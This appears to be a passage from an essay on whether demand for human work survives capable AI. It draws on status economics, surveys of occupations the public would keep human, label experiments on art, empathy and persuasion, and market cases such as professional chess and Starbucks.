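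In this world goods can't serve as payment, because everyone already has them. A tailor who spends a month on a coat would want other people's time in return, perhaps a musician's or a cook's. But the customer may have no skill the tailor wants, so Alfano and Maffettone expect people to keep using money and looking for jobs. Some inequality would also remain, because customers would value some people's time far more than others'. Alfano and Maffettone admit that the argument would fail if the machine could copy people, since human time would then no longer be scarce.

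Things people want for status are positional goods, which people value because they have more or better than others. Growth can't make positional goods plentiful for everyone, so demand for them doesn't run out. But human time is only one of many possible positional goods. Alfano and Maffettone use Van Gogh's paintings as an example, and collecting those doesn't employ any painters.

Trammell adds that people can also compete for status by investing. Owners buy sports teams, racehorses and newspapers partly because owning them is impressive, and some very rich people care about where they rank among the richest. Spending on an entourage shrinks a fortune while investing in robots or rockets grows it, so wealth would gradually collect in the hands of people who prefer to compete by owning things. Once machines can build machines without human help, two such people trying to outdo each other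 could be enough to push the labor share toward zero.

This reply is a good argument against the idea that status would keep labor's share of income high, but it shows less about whether ordinary people would have work. Even if two trillionaires ignored everyone else, a nurse and a tailor could still want each other's services and pay for them. How well they lived would depend on whether they could also afford machine-made goods and housing.

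Both the relational sector and status hiring need customers with money. In an earlier essay, Imas described how an economy might shrink if AI replaced most workers, because the owners would already have all they wanted and the unemployed couldn't buy anything. He now thinks comparative wants make this less likely, since the owners would keep looking for things that others couldn't have. If ownership were widely spread, millions of households could hire one another's members as teachers, cooks and coaches. But if one person in a hundred owned everything, each owner would have to hire 99 people for the owners to employ everyone else directly. An owner who hired people for companionship would run out of time to spend with them long before reaching 99, but one who hired them to display status might not.

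## What people say should stay in human hands

Researchers can use surveys to find out whether parents want a human babysitter or just want their child kept safe, which spending figures can't show. In *Performance or Principle*, Simon Friis and James Riley (2025) asked American adults about 940 occupations, from clergy to file clerks. They found that the public supported automating more than half of them if AI did the work better and more cheaply, and firmly opposed automating about one in eight.

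### Two kinds of objection

Someone who doesn't want an AI accountant may expect it to get the sums wrong. Friis and Riley call this a performance-based objection, and it should fade as AI improves. A principle-based objection remains even if the AI does the job better and at lower cost. A parent might think, for example, that leaving a toddler with a machine is wrong however safe the machine is.

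To tell the two apart, Friis and Riley had 2,357 people rate a sample of the occupations twice, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Participants first considered AI as it is now, then imagined AI that could outperform people at the job for less money. If someone opposed automation the first time and supported it the second, their objection was about performance. Friis and Riley also developed a 1-to-7 scale of moral repugnance, which measures how strongly people feel that using AI in a job is wrong whatever its benefits. It covers concerns about human dignity, betrayal and things that nobody should do.

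With present AI, the public supported automating 30 percent of occupations, or about 282. With better and cheaper AI, support rose to 58 percent, or about 545. People still opposed automating 12 percent, or about 113, because they found it morally repugnant.

That leaves about 30 percent of occupations, where people still opposed using AI even if it were better and cheaper, but didn't feel a strong moral aversion to it. Some participants may have doubted that AI could ever be so good, and others may have worried about people losing their jobs. If every objection that remains despite the promise of better and cheaper AI counts as principle-based, such objections could apply to as many as 42 percent of occupations. The 12 percent figure includes only those where people also felt a strong moral aversion.

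Performance also matters to people thinking about their own jobs. Stanford HAI's *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 45 percent of 1,500 surveyed workers in 104 occupations doubted that AI systems were accurate and reliable. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) asked participants to explain their views in writing, then sorted the answers into cost-benefit reasoning, which considers an action's consequences, and rule-based reasoning, which treats an action as right or wrong in itself. This is close to Friis and Riley's distinction, but it relies on people knowing why they object.

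### The jobs people would protect

The economist's blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists ten of the repugnance scores.

| High scores | Repugnance (1–7) | Low scores | Repugnance (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
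| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Athletes and sports competitors | 5.52 | File clerks | 2.17 |

Each participant in the survey rated ten occupations, for a total of 23,570 ratings, but each occupation received only about 25. If individual answers typically differ from the average by 2 points, an average of 25 answers could easily be off by 0.8. Clergy may therefore rank above athletes only by chance, although chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between either of them and file clerks. The survey is also more reliable for estimating roughly how many occupations people would protect than for determining whether they would protect a particular one.

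The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that the jobs people want to protect tend to involve caregiving, emotional labor, public speaking or spiritual leadership. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, also lists artists and funeral directors. Most of these jobs fit Susskind's reasons why people prefer human work. People admire what artists and athletes achieve, and they want empathy from a therapist or a funeral director.

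Judges are a different case, because few people see a hearing officer for companionship. An administrative law judge has power over individuals, such as when deciding whether someone gets disability benefits. Transportation planners also affect people's lives when they work out where roads and bus routes should go, yet hardly anyone seems to find an AI planner repugnant. Perhaps people object more to a machine judging an individual than to one planning for a whole city. Two occupations are thin evidence, but if this is true, AI could take over a good deal of coordination without offending many people.

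Friis and Riley found that the occupations where the public resists AI pay more than others and disproportionately employ White workers and women. They warn that this resistance could therefore worsen economic and racial inequality while somewhat reducing gender inequality. These occupations pay more only on average. Childcare workers, for example, are among the lowest-paid people in the country.

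The number of workers in these occupations is harder to estimate, because the 12 percent figure counts every occupation equally, although there are far more childcare workers than athletes. About 160 million people work in the United States, or some 170,000 per occupation on this list. If the 113 protected occupations were of average size, they would employ about 19 million people. There are several million home health and personal care aides, so whether the public would protect them affects that total more than whether it would protect judges, athletes and clergy. The Harvard Business School AI Institute mentions cashiers, another very large group, as an occupation where the public accepts automation that AI can't yet fully deliver.

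Even 19 million protected jobs would leave seven out of eight American workers in jobs that the public doesn't insist on keeping human, so the protected occupations would have to grow about eightfold to employ everyone. But people can prefer a human without being appalled by the alternative, as when a diner would rather have a human waiter. This is why Imas can count nearly 50 million Americans in his more relational categories, and why the 12 percent isn't an upper limit on the work people might want from each other.

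### How the question changes the answer

Other pollsters have asked what role AI should play in an activity, which is a much weaker question than whether it should replace the people who do it. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025. Seventy-three percent wanted AI to play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and about two-thirds wanted it to play none in judging whether two people could fall in love. Yet 46 percent accepted at least a small role for AI in mental health support, even though therapists score near the top of the repugnance scale.

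In Kennedy and colleagues' survey, 70 percent of people thought AI should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in claims for government benefits. Yet the Harvard Business School AI Institute cites fraud examiners as an occupation where AI is capable but people reject it. The two findings are compatible if people want a machine to flag suspicious claims and a human to decide whom to accuse. Friis and Riley's participants also liked AI much better as an assistant, and 94 to 96 percent endorsed it as a tool that supports human work, according to Poznań University of Economics and Business.

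Nearly everyone could therefore get the arrangement they asked for and still have AI make most of the decisions. An examiner who accuses everyone the AI flags is in effect leaving the decision to the AI, as is an underwriter who signs three hundred AI-prepared decisions a day.

A small change in how a role is described can also change people's opinion of it. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 people considered either an AI that checks whether others follow moral rules or one that makes moral decisions itself. The average preference for AI was 46.89 for checking and 34.47 for deciding, though answers varied widely in both groups, with standard deviations of more than 34 points. In the group that considered checking, 35 percent mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18 percent in the other group. Albania's government made a similar argument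 for Diella. People who disliked AI making moral decisions often said that such decisions are too emotional, subjective or complex for a machine.

Sixty percent of Americans oppose AI having a role in decisions about how to govern the country, according to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025). It is less clear what they would count as a role. Many might object to an AI president but not to an AI transportation planner or software that forecasts the effects of a tax.

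In a survey of 2,122 American adults by Johns Hopkins University researchers, more than 73 percent wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). Such a right is much weaker than a ban on AI doctors, because anyone who preferred the machine could still use it. Its value would depend on how long patients had to wait for a human.

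In March 2026, CBS News and YouGov asked 2,500 American adults what they would be comfortable having AI do. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* reports that people were fairly comfortable with AI proofreading and searching online, but less comfortable with it making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes, handling their money or driving their taxis. Mistakes in these tasks can be expensive or dangerous, so much of the discomfort may be about how well AI would perform rather than a belief that the work inherently needs a human.

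Nearly all of this evidence is American, and Americans may be unusual. In a 2026 Pew survey of several countries, 71 percent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, making the United States the third most pessimistic country on that question (TechSpot, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*, 2026). People who fear for their jobs may be quicker to call a machine's work wrong.

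*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) covers nine countries but concerns only the military. Participants said whether they agreed that a human should always control a machine's life-and-death decisions, that autonomous weapons break basic ethical rules, and that using lethal ones is morally wrong. These questions are meant to measure objections of principle, but they don't vary how well the weapons perform. The answers therefore don't separate people who object on principle from people who agree only because they expect machines to shoot the wrong people. Friis and Riley's second question deals with this problem better, because respondents had to assume that the machine is good at the job.

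### Would people stick to their refusals?

It is hard to imagine a machine being good at a job when nobody has seen one do it well. People can easily picture an AI that files documents faster than a clerk, but they may not agree on what would make an AI a better priest. Someone who rejects an AI therapist in a survey may be picturing a slightly improved version of today's chatbots. Some of what looks like an objection on principle could therefore be doubt about performance, and it might weaken once people had used a capable AI. Experience could also increase opposition, if people who accepted an AI judge in a survey felt differently when one ruled against them.

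People who refuse AI in a survey also don't have to pay for their choice. Friis and Riley told participants that the AI would be cheaper, but a mother who calls robot childcare repugnant might reconsider if she actually had to choose between a human nursery at $1,500 a month and a robot at $100. People already seem to use AI for things they don't fully trust it with. Kyle Dropp of the polling company Morning Consult, which surveyed 1,501 American adults in May 2026, said that people were using it for health, money and legal decisions although "trust hasn't caught up to usage" (Washington AI Network, *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide*, 2026). Observing what people choose in experiments is a better test of how firm their refusals are than asking them.

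If people changed their minds about keeping a job in human hands, the effect would depend on whether customers or the law protected that job. If 73 percent of people reject religious advice from AI, the rest could still support a large business selling it. A law against selling it could stop that business, even if many of the people who voted for the law were privately tempted to buy the advice.

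So far, Americans have become more worried about AI as it has become more familiar. In Pew surveys reported by Kennedy and colleagues, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. It rose to 52 percent in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and was still 50 percent in 2025. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18 percent in 2021 to 10 percent in 2025. By February 2026, about half of American adults used chatbots, and roughly a quarter used them every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

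On nearly every question in the Morning Consult survey, the answers of people who use AI daily differed from those of the country as a whole by 20 to 40 points. Using AI may have changed their minds, or people who already liked it may have been more likely to start using it. A survey that followed the same people over several years could help separate these explanations.

Younger people aren't obviously more willing to hand things over to AI. In Kennedy and colleagues' survey, 61 percent of adults under 30 thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with about four in ten of those aged 65 and over. Of the younger group, 58 percent expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Pew Research Center (2026) found that in February 2026 young adults were again more skeptical about AI's future impact, while older adults were more unsure. CBS News found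 only slight differences by age in what people would be comfortable letting AI do.

These trends concern AI in general, and opinion about particular roles could move differently. For example, someone may worry more about AI every year and still stop minding an AI tutor. None of these adults had a capable AI tutor or companion in early childhood, so their answers may be a poor guide to what people who did would say.

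People also can't refuse AI if they don't know it is there. A patient who insists on a human doctor, for example, may never learn that the doctor is reading out an AI's diagnosis. When Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026, many were unsure whether AI played any part in their health care, and they wanted to be told if it did. In the 2025 survey, 76 percent thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether a person or an AI had made a picture, video or text, but 53 percent had little or no confidence that they could.

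## Experiments on how people treat human and machine work

Surveys show that people want human work, but experiments can also measure what they would give up to get it. Researchers usually show all participants the same picture, but tell a random half that a person made it and the other half that an AI did. Since the picture is identical, any difference in what the two groups would pay comes from the label.

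In a blind comparison, people judge human and machine work without being told which is which, so only quality can affect their judgment. Outside the laboratory, people weigh who made something alongside its quality and price. A shopper might pay $10 extra for a lamp because a person made it, yet still buy the machine-made one if it costs $30 less or gives better light. Experiments that label work as human or machine-made measure the $10 premium, while blind comparisons measure the difference in quality but not the effect of price.

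### Pictures and stories

In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, Horton, White and Iyengar (2023) ran six experiments on art labels with a total of nearly 3,000 people, according to Nautilus. They used 14 minor works by well-known artists, including Paul Gauguin and Andy Warhol, and 14 AI imitations of those artists' styles. In a pretest, people generally couldn't tell the two apart, even when they felt strongly that they could. The researchers then labeled the images at random, so a real Gauguin might carry an AI label.

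Columbia Business School reports that in one exercise, people valued art with an AI label 62 percent less than human work. Human work gained a premium only when people saw it beside work with an AI label. People also placed a lower value on pictures that a human had made with some help from AI.

It is less clear whether the label changes how art makes people feel. East Carolina University's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) describes a study there in which human and AI art stirred similar emotions, although participants thought the human pieces more valuable and more complex. But Columbia Business School's *Why AI Art Leaves Us Unimpressed* draws on five studies in which people felt less awe and empathy when they believed an AI had made a painting or poem.

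The label seems to matter less, though, when people have to pay than when they only say how valuable a picture is. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had GPT-4 write a short story and gave the first half to 654 people, some of whom thought a human had written it. Those who knew it was by an AI judged it more harshly, but they gave up just as much of their pay and agreed to just as much dull typing as the others to read the ending. They also spent no less time reading the story. Yet almost 40 percent of participants said afterward that they would have paid less for the story if an AI had written it, according to a copy of the researchers' article on WordDisk.

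Many of these readers apparently believed they had a preference but didn't act on it. However, someone halfway through a story may want to know how it ends no matter who wrote it, and might well pick the book by a person when choosing between two unopened ones.

An experiment that compares only two labels also can't show whether people are penalizing the machine or rewarding the human, because that requires a group who see no label. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion*, had such a group judge product advertisements and campaign messages on themes like "get more exercise". Human experts wrote some of the texts, ChatGPT wrote others, and the rest were joint efforts. The texts ChatGPT wrote alone got the highest average satisfaction, MIT IDE (2023) reports. Learning the source raised people's opinion of the human texts but didn't lower their opinion of the AI ones,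 according to MIT Sloan.

If that pattern holds more widely, a law requiring sellers to disclose AI work would help human workers without making people enjoy machine work less. The pattern may not hold for fiction and art, where people seem to care more about the author than they do with advertisements. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) found a persistent bias against creative work once people learned that an AI had written it, and linked the bias to authenticity.

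### What exclusivity adds

Imas's forecast of a large relational sector draws on experiments about people's desire for things others can't have. Imas and Graelin Mandel recently had people bid for physical art prints whose descriptions mentioned different amounts of AI involvement. Bidders valued a human-made print 44 percent more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many. For an AI-generated print, the increase was 21 percent. Imas's summary doesn't give the number of bidders or the amounts they bid, so it is hard to judge how precise these percentages are.

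The percentages also don't measure the human premium directly. Suppose either print would sell for $10 if there were many copies. A sole copy would then sell for $14.40 if a person made it and $12.10 if an AI did, so the human print would sell for 19 percent more. If people already preferred the human print when copies were common, the full premium would be larger.

The earlier experiments in Imas and Madarasz (2023), *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, are better documented. In one, 118 people who had each just earned $15 in a laboratory got the chance to buy a custom T-shirt. They wrote down the most they would pay, and the experimenter then drew a price at random. Anyone who had written a higher figure bought a shirt at that price. People had reason to write their true maximum, because a false one could only make them miss a shirt at a price they would accept or buy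 one at a price they thought too high.

There were enough shirts for everyone, so participants weren't bidding against each other. But in some sessions the experimenter rolled a die to pick one to three people who couldn't buy a shirt at any price. The median offer from the others was $5, compared with $2.50 in sessions where everyone could buy.

The effect was smaller online, where 100 people with $10 each to spend made offers for a print of a painting by one of the researchers. The median offer was $4 if everyone could buy the print and $6 if a random 40 percent of people couldn't. Imas's essay describes this as nearly doubling, which is closer to the result for the 53 percent of participants who offered more when others couldn't buy it, whose median rose from $5 to $9. Another 22 percent offered less, perhaps because they disliked the unfairness.

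Imas and Madarasz also tested whether it matters how much the excluded people want the item. In an online experiment with 446 participants, some learned that the people who might miss out wanted the print at least as much as they did. They offered 68 cents more, on a base of $3.67, when three people might miss out instead of one. Participants who learned that the others wanted the print no more than they did didn't raise their offers. So people were paying to have something that others wanted and couldn't get, not simply treating scarcity as a sign of quality.

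None of the experiments with Madarasz involved AI, and they don't show that people prefer human work. A roll of a die was enough to make a T-shirt exclusive. Companies do much the same with factory goods. The Chinese phone maker OnePlus, for example, let a random few of its interested customers buy its flagship phone. Exclusivity helps human workers only as long as people doubt that a machine's product can be scarce. The experiment with Mandel suggests that many doubt it, but AI prints still gained 21 percent in value from exclusivity, and a company that could prove it had destroyed the file might gain more.

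### Sympathy, verdicts and sermons

The most informative experiments on services vary both who did the work and who people think did it. In Yin, Jia and Wakslak's *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), people described a difficult situation and received replies. Replies written by an AI made them feel more heard than replies written by humans, but they felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. The most comforting reply might therefore be one written by an AI but presented as a human's, which would give anyone who sells emotional support a reason to lie about who wrote it.

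Rubin, Li and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 people for *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025). To test the effect of the label alone, they had an AI write all the replies and credited some to humans. People rated replies they thought came from humans as more empathic and supportive. The gap came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, which fits Susskind's view that people want a companion who can feel. The label seems to matter less for replies that only show understanding, so a customer with a billing problem may not mind a machine, while someone in mourning probably would.

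In court, people seem to care more about how well the judge does the job. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia had people rate the fairness of imaginary legal proceedings. Participants rated a human judge as fairer than an AI, but the gap shrank if the AI held a hearing and gave a decision people could follow. In some circumstances, they rated the AI court as fair as the human one. The gap had more to do with doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than with a feeling that a machine couldn't understand the person in front of it.

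This is a little surprising, because Friis and Riley's participants ranked administrative law judges among the occupations they most wanted to protect on moral grounds. People asked whether a procedure is fair may think of errors and appeals, while those asked whether it is repugnant may picture a machine passing judgment on a person. No participant in either study had a real case at stake.

Jackson, Yam and colleagues studied visitors to a Buddhist temple in Japan for *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023). Some visitors heard a sermon from a robot called Mindar, while others heard a human preacher. Those who heard Mindar found their preacher less credible and reported weaker religious commitment. Visitors weren't assigned at random, so the groups may have differed to begin with. But the result was similar in a Taoist temple where the researchers chose at random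 who heard a robot.

A robot in a temple differs from a priest in its face, voice and movements as well as in being a machine. Some of the lost credibility could therefore be a reaction to a clumsy performance, which later robots might improve. The researchers' explanation is that people want a preacher who has a mind and can believe what he preaches. In that case, a better robot would help only if it convinced the congregation that it had a mind.

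### When people don't know who did the work

People who don't know whether a human or a machine made a work often like the machine's work at least as much as the human's. *Human Perception of Art in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (van Hees et al., 2023) paired 50 lesser-known paintings by famous artists with 50 images in similar styles from DALL·E 2, an early image generator. The 127 people asked which picture they liked more generally chose the AI's. Another 137 people tried to pick out the AI images and did somewhat better than chance.

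In *The Creativity of AI*, researchers commissioned drawings from people and used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce versions of them. In the landscape part of the experiment, participants rated the AI drawings as more creative and bid more for them at auction. Visible errors in the AI drawings didn't put participants off and may have made the drawings seem more creative. It is unclear from the published summary whether the bidders knew which drawings came from a machine.

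The largest experiment comparing a human service with an AI one tested persuasion. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children, and paid them £140 an hour, with prizes for the best. Each participant chatted by text for about ten minutes with either a canvasser or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, an effect more than three times as large. Participants also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

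The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, though some may have guessed. In related experiments on political opinions, the AI typically wrote 294 words in under a second, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, people found it more humanlike, but it was only about as persuasive as debaters who had practiced against it. Its advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply in a conversation.

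In the donation experiment, what the AI could do in a ten-minute text conversation with a stranger outweighed any advantage the canvassers had from being human. This doesn't show that people are indifferent to human contact. Canvassers might do better face to face, and a friend or a family doctor might have an advantage over AI that a stranger lacks.

Openly labeling the AI might have changed the result, though perhaps not by much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labeling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. An argument can be equally good whoever makes it, but sympathy seems to lose some of its value if nobody feels it. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect on donations from either the AI or the canvassers.

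### How large a gap could the human premium cover?

A buyer will choose the human version over the machine version only if its extra value to her exceeds its extra price. The table puts three of the experiments on a common scale by assuming that the human version is worth $50 to the buyer. The middle row also assumes that the two prints would be worth the same if copies were common.

| Experiment | Value of the machine version | Most extra she would pay for the human version |
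|---|---|---|
| Art labels (Horton and colleagues) | $19 | $31 |
| Sole copies of prints (Imas and Mandel) | $42 | $8 |
| Ending of a short story (Abel and Johnson) | $50 | $0 |

Even the largest of these premiums wouldn't support much human labor at today's wages. If a machine-made picture costs almost nothing, a painter can charge about $31 at that premium. If the picture takes her two hours, she earns about $15 an hour before paying for canvas and paint. At the premiums in the other two rows, she could hardly cover her materials.

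But the $31 premium comes from people with ordinary incomes. If machine-made goods became as plentiful as in Trammell's first example, the premium could grow a great deal in dollars even if tastes stayed the same. An average also hides the customers who matter most to a small business. A potter needs only a few hundred people who care who made their bowls.

The experiments are weaker evidence about large gaps in quality. A direct test would keep improving the machine's version until people who prefer a human chose it instead. The studies of sympathy and robot courts suggest that some would, since a better message or a proper hearing offset at least part of the label's negative effect. Most of these experiments also used AI much weaker than today's, such as GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and the older DALL·E 2.

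Heinrich (2026), in *Valuing AI Art*, registered a design that could help separate how much people value a work's quality from how much they value its origin. Participants would bid real money on artworks and on mugs with poems on them, but only some would be told whether a person or an AI made the work. The uninformed group's bids would show how much people value the quality alone, and any difference between the two groups would be the value they place on origin.

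Even so, findings about mugs may not apply to kindergartens. Participants in these experiments risked at most a few dollars or pounds, and most spent less than an hour with the work. A parent choosing a teacher commits years of a child's life, and may care far more about having a human. Years of exposure could also weaken that preference, as families get used to a robot tutor and see it teach their child to read.

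### Proving that a person did the work

All of these premiums depend on customers believing the label. People in a laboratory have little reason to doubt what researchers tell them, but a seller in a market can gain up to $31 by printing "made by hand" on a machine-made picture, and buyers usually can't tell by looking.

False "handmade" labels can hurt honest sellers badly. Suppose buyers value a picture at $50 if a person made it and at $19 if a machine did, and a painter needs $40 to stay in business. If buyers think 80 percent of "handmade" pictures are genuine, they will pay about $44 for one, and the painter can continue. If they think only half are genuine, they will pay $34.50, and she will quit. A larger share of the remaining pictures is then fake, so buyers offer even less, and the price falls toward $19. With these numbers, the decline begins once buyers believe that fewer than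 about two-thirds of the labels are true. Painters could then be unable to make a living from handmade pictures even if buyers wanted them as much as before.

Suspicion alone may cause some of this damage. In the study by Rubin and colleagues, people who suspected that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply found the reply less empathic, though no one had told them AI was involved. A therapist who writes every word herself could lose clients who suspect her of using AI because other therapists do.

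Imas expects new jobs to include "provenance certifiers", who vouch for where a thing came from. According to WordDisk, a flood of AI-made books has already led the Authors Guild to create a labeling scheme. A certifier would have to decide what counts as human work, because a painter can copy an AI's composition by hand and a doctor can read out an AI's diagnosis. Horton and colleagues found that participants marked down work even when AI had only assisted. If nearly everyone uses some AI, a strict label would exclude most human workers, while a loose one might not reassure the customers who care.

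This problem is much smaller for services that people provide in person. A diner can see that her waiter is human, at least until robots become very lifelike, and an audience can watch a pianist's hands. A novelist, an illustrator or a counselor who works by text has no such proof, and the easiest way to provide it may be to do part of the work in front of the customer.

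## What happened in markets where machines already do the job

Chess players perform for an audience, and machines have played better than they do for decades. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who had wondered whether anyone would still sponsor or cover his matches once people thought the best player in the world was a machine. Weavers have competed with machines for much longer. We can learn more from markets like these than from an hour-long laboratory experiment about what people pay for once a machine can do the job, although other things were changing at the same time.

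### Chess

For some years after Deep Blue's win, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer playing alone. Kasparov promoted this "centaur" chess, and optimists saw it as a model for other jobs. Then in 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero taught itself chess within a day and played a hundred games against the strongest existing program without losing one. It is no longer clear that a person adds anything to a computer's play. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that businesses will go through a phase of human-AI teams. In chess, that phase lasted no more than about twenty years.

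People kept playing each other anyway. Chess.com, the largest chess site, had one million members in 2010, 100 million in 2022 and 200 million in 2025, according to *Chess Stats*. Many of these accounts must be idle, since *The Board Report* (2026), the company's first-quarter summary, gives 252 million members but an average of only 9.7 million daily users. Even so, members played 23,035,551 games on February 17, 2026, not counting games against computers, according to *State of Chess* (2026). The boom shows that strong machines needn't ruin a game, but not that they make it more popular, since lockdowns, Netflix shows and streaming all helped chess grow.

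Almost none of those games paid anyone a wage. Players who want a human opponent can find one for free, because the opponent wants the same thing. Chess.com mainly sells them a place to meet. It makes more than $100 million a year, according to Sherwood News' *How the Chess.com empire makes more than $100M a year*. In 2023 it ran a tour with a record $2 million in prizes, less than 2 percent of what it makes in a year. In 2026 the investment firm CVC agreed to invest in the company. Imas expects that demand for people will create paid work, but chess players mostly meet that demand for each other for free.

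Watching chess is closer to buying a human performance. In his Forethought essay, Trammell says that people spend more in total to watch humans play than to watch bots, and the viewing figures fit this. The 2024 Candidates Tournament, which picks the world champion's challenger, had up to 215,000 viewers at once, according to Stream Hatchet's *Chess streaming proves its staying power with the Candidates Tournament 2024*. The best-known championship for chess programs drew about 229,000 users over the 24-day opening stage of its tenth season, according to Chessdom's *Chess bits*. The figure for programs is several years older and predates the online chess boom, so the gap today could be smaller. But the programs were already much stronger than human players, so most viewers evidently wanted something other than the strongest play.

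This audience supports very few players. In 2024, 17 players won at least $100,000 in prizes, according to *The Top Chess Prizewinners In 2024, And How Much They Won*, and the new world champion, D. Gukesh, won nearly $1.6 million. The 2026 world championship match has a prize fund of $2.5 million, according to The Indian Express' *Gukesh vs Sindarov, World Chess Championship 2026* (2026). The 2024 match had the same prize fund.

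Below that level, earnings fall quickly. Levin's *'Being A Chess Professional (In Europe) Sucks'* reports the Austrian grandmaster Felix Blohberger as saying that nobody outside the world's top 30 can live from playing alone. He earned about €30,000 in 2024, and only a third to a half of it came from playing. Grandmaster Alex Colovic, in *The Death of the Professional*, puts the cutoff at about the top 50, though he calls the number arbitrary. In August 2026 England's top-rated player, Nikita Vitiugov, said he had effectively quit professional chess. His rating of 2666 put him among the world's hundred best, but he said that playing isn't profitable below 2700 (World Chess' *'Below 2700, Chess Doesn't Pay'*). More than a thousand people hold the grandmaster title, so by these estimates fewer than one in twenty of them can make a living from playing alone.

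Some of the prize money comes from patrons rather than fans. The billionaire Rex Sinquefield backs the Grand Chess Tour, which offers $2 million in 2026, according to Front Office Sports (2026). A rich society might have many such patrons, but players would then depend on the tastes of a few wealthy people.

None of the three grandmasters blames computers. Blohberger complains about the cost of living and about prizes and club fees that haven't risen in decades, while Colovic mentions smaller prize funds and much stronger young competitors. Computers may have helped produce those competitors, since any child with a phone can now train against a program that would beat Kasparov. But much of the problem would exist even without chess computers, because fans can watch the world's best player as easily as the hundredth best and so have little reason to pay the hundredth.

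Many grandmasters teach instead. Blohberger said that American grandmasters rarely charge less than $80 for coaching, while €30 is standard in parts of Eastern Europe. But teaching may be easier to automate than competing, because someone who just wants to improve has less reason than a spectator to insist on a human. According to *The Board Report*, a million Chess.com users had already tried the site's new automated coaches, and new users in India would soon get one based on the former world champion Viswanathan Anand by default.

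Keeping the games human also takes a lot of policing. In June 2026, Chess.com closed 148,623 accounts under its fair-play rules, which forbid help from chess programs, according to *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026). Eighteen of them belonged to players with official titles. Painters and novelists who want to prove that they did their own work face a similar problem, but they have no central site that can check each step of their work.

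### Coffee, taxis and company

Starbucks is Imas's main example of a company that automated too much. Machines that can make its drinks without baristas have existed for years, and managers tried to raise thin profit margins by mechanizing the work and cutting staff. According to Imas, the company then decided this was a mistake, hired more baristas per store and began to roll back the automation. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had led more customers to stay in the cafés.

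Ceramic cups and good chairs aren't human labor, though. Customers may have stayed because the café was a nicer place to sit, or because more staff meant a shorter wait. Imas gives no sales or staffing figures to help separate these explanations. A better test would compare two similar cafés with the same chairs, cups and waiting times, one with baristas and one without.

The reversal shows that a large company with a strong reason to cut labor decided it had cut too much. But the company was comparing baristas with machines that could do little besides make a latte. Baristas would find it harder to compete with a robot that could also wipe the tables and remember a regular customer's name. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, AI took over the manager's job while people still made the coffee, so the work that customers see may not be the first to be automated.

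Trammell thinks many people already prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber with a human driver, and he expects nearly everyone to eventually, especially once a robot comes along to help with the bags. Lower fares would then not save the driver's job, because rich passengers who preferred the Waymo wouldn't take the Uber even if it were free, just as most people wouldn't go back to a slow, bumpy horse.

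Trammell offers no fares or market shares to support this. Even if passengers paid more for a Waymo on the same route, they might be paying for a cleaner car or a smoother ride, not for the lack of a driver. The discomfort with AI taxis in the CBS News poll may also fade after a few safe trips, leaving only the question of whether people enjoy having a driver. Some do, but others would rather the driver didn't talk to them.

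Not everyone prefers a human for company or comfort, even though one would expect that preference to be strongest where empathy matters most. People use artificial companions on apps such as Replika and Character.AI, and nearly half of the Americans in Kennedy and colleagues' survey accepted some role for AI in mental health support.

The number of people who use such apps would still be a poor measure of how many prefer them to people. An app costs little and is available at three in the morning, when therapists' offices are closed and friends are asleep, so someone who talks to it then hasn't chosen it over a person. It would be stronger evidence if people who had a good therapist they could easily afford canceled their appointments and kept the app.

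### Recordings and factory goods

A phonograph record can replace a concert, but the listener still hears a human singer. People who bought records had less need of the singers who performed nearby. Film had a similar effect on acting. Trammell points out that people spend much more in total on movies than on live theater, although a theater ticket often costs more. Audiences can therefore still want human performers while a few famous ones replace many local ones.

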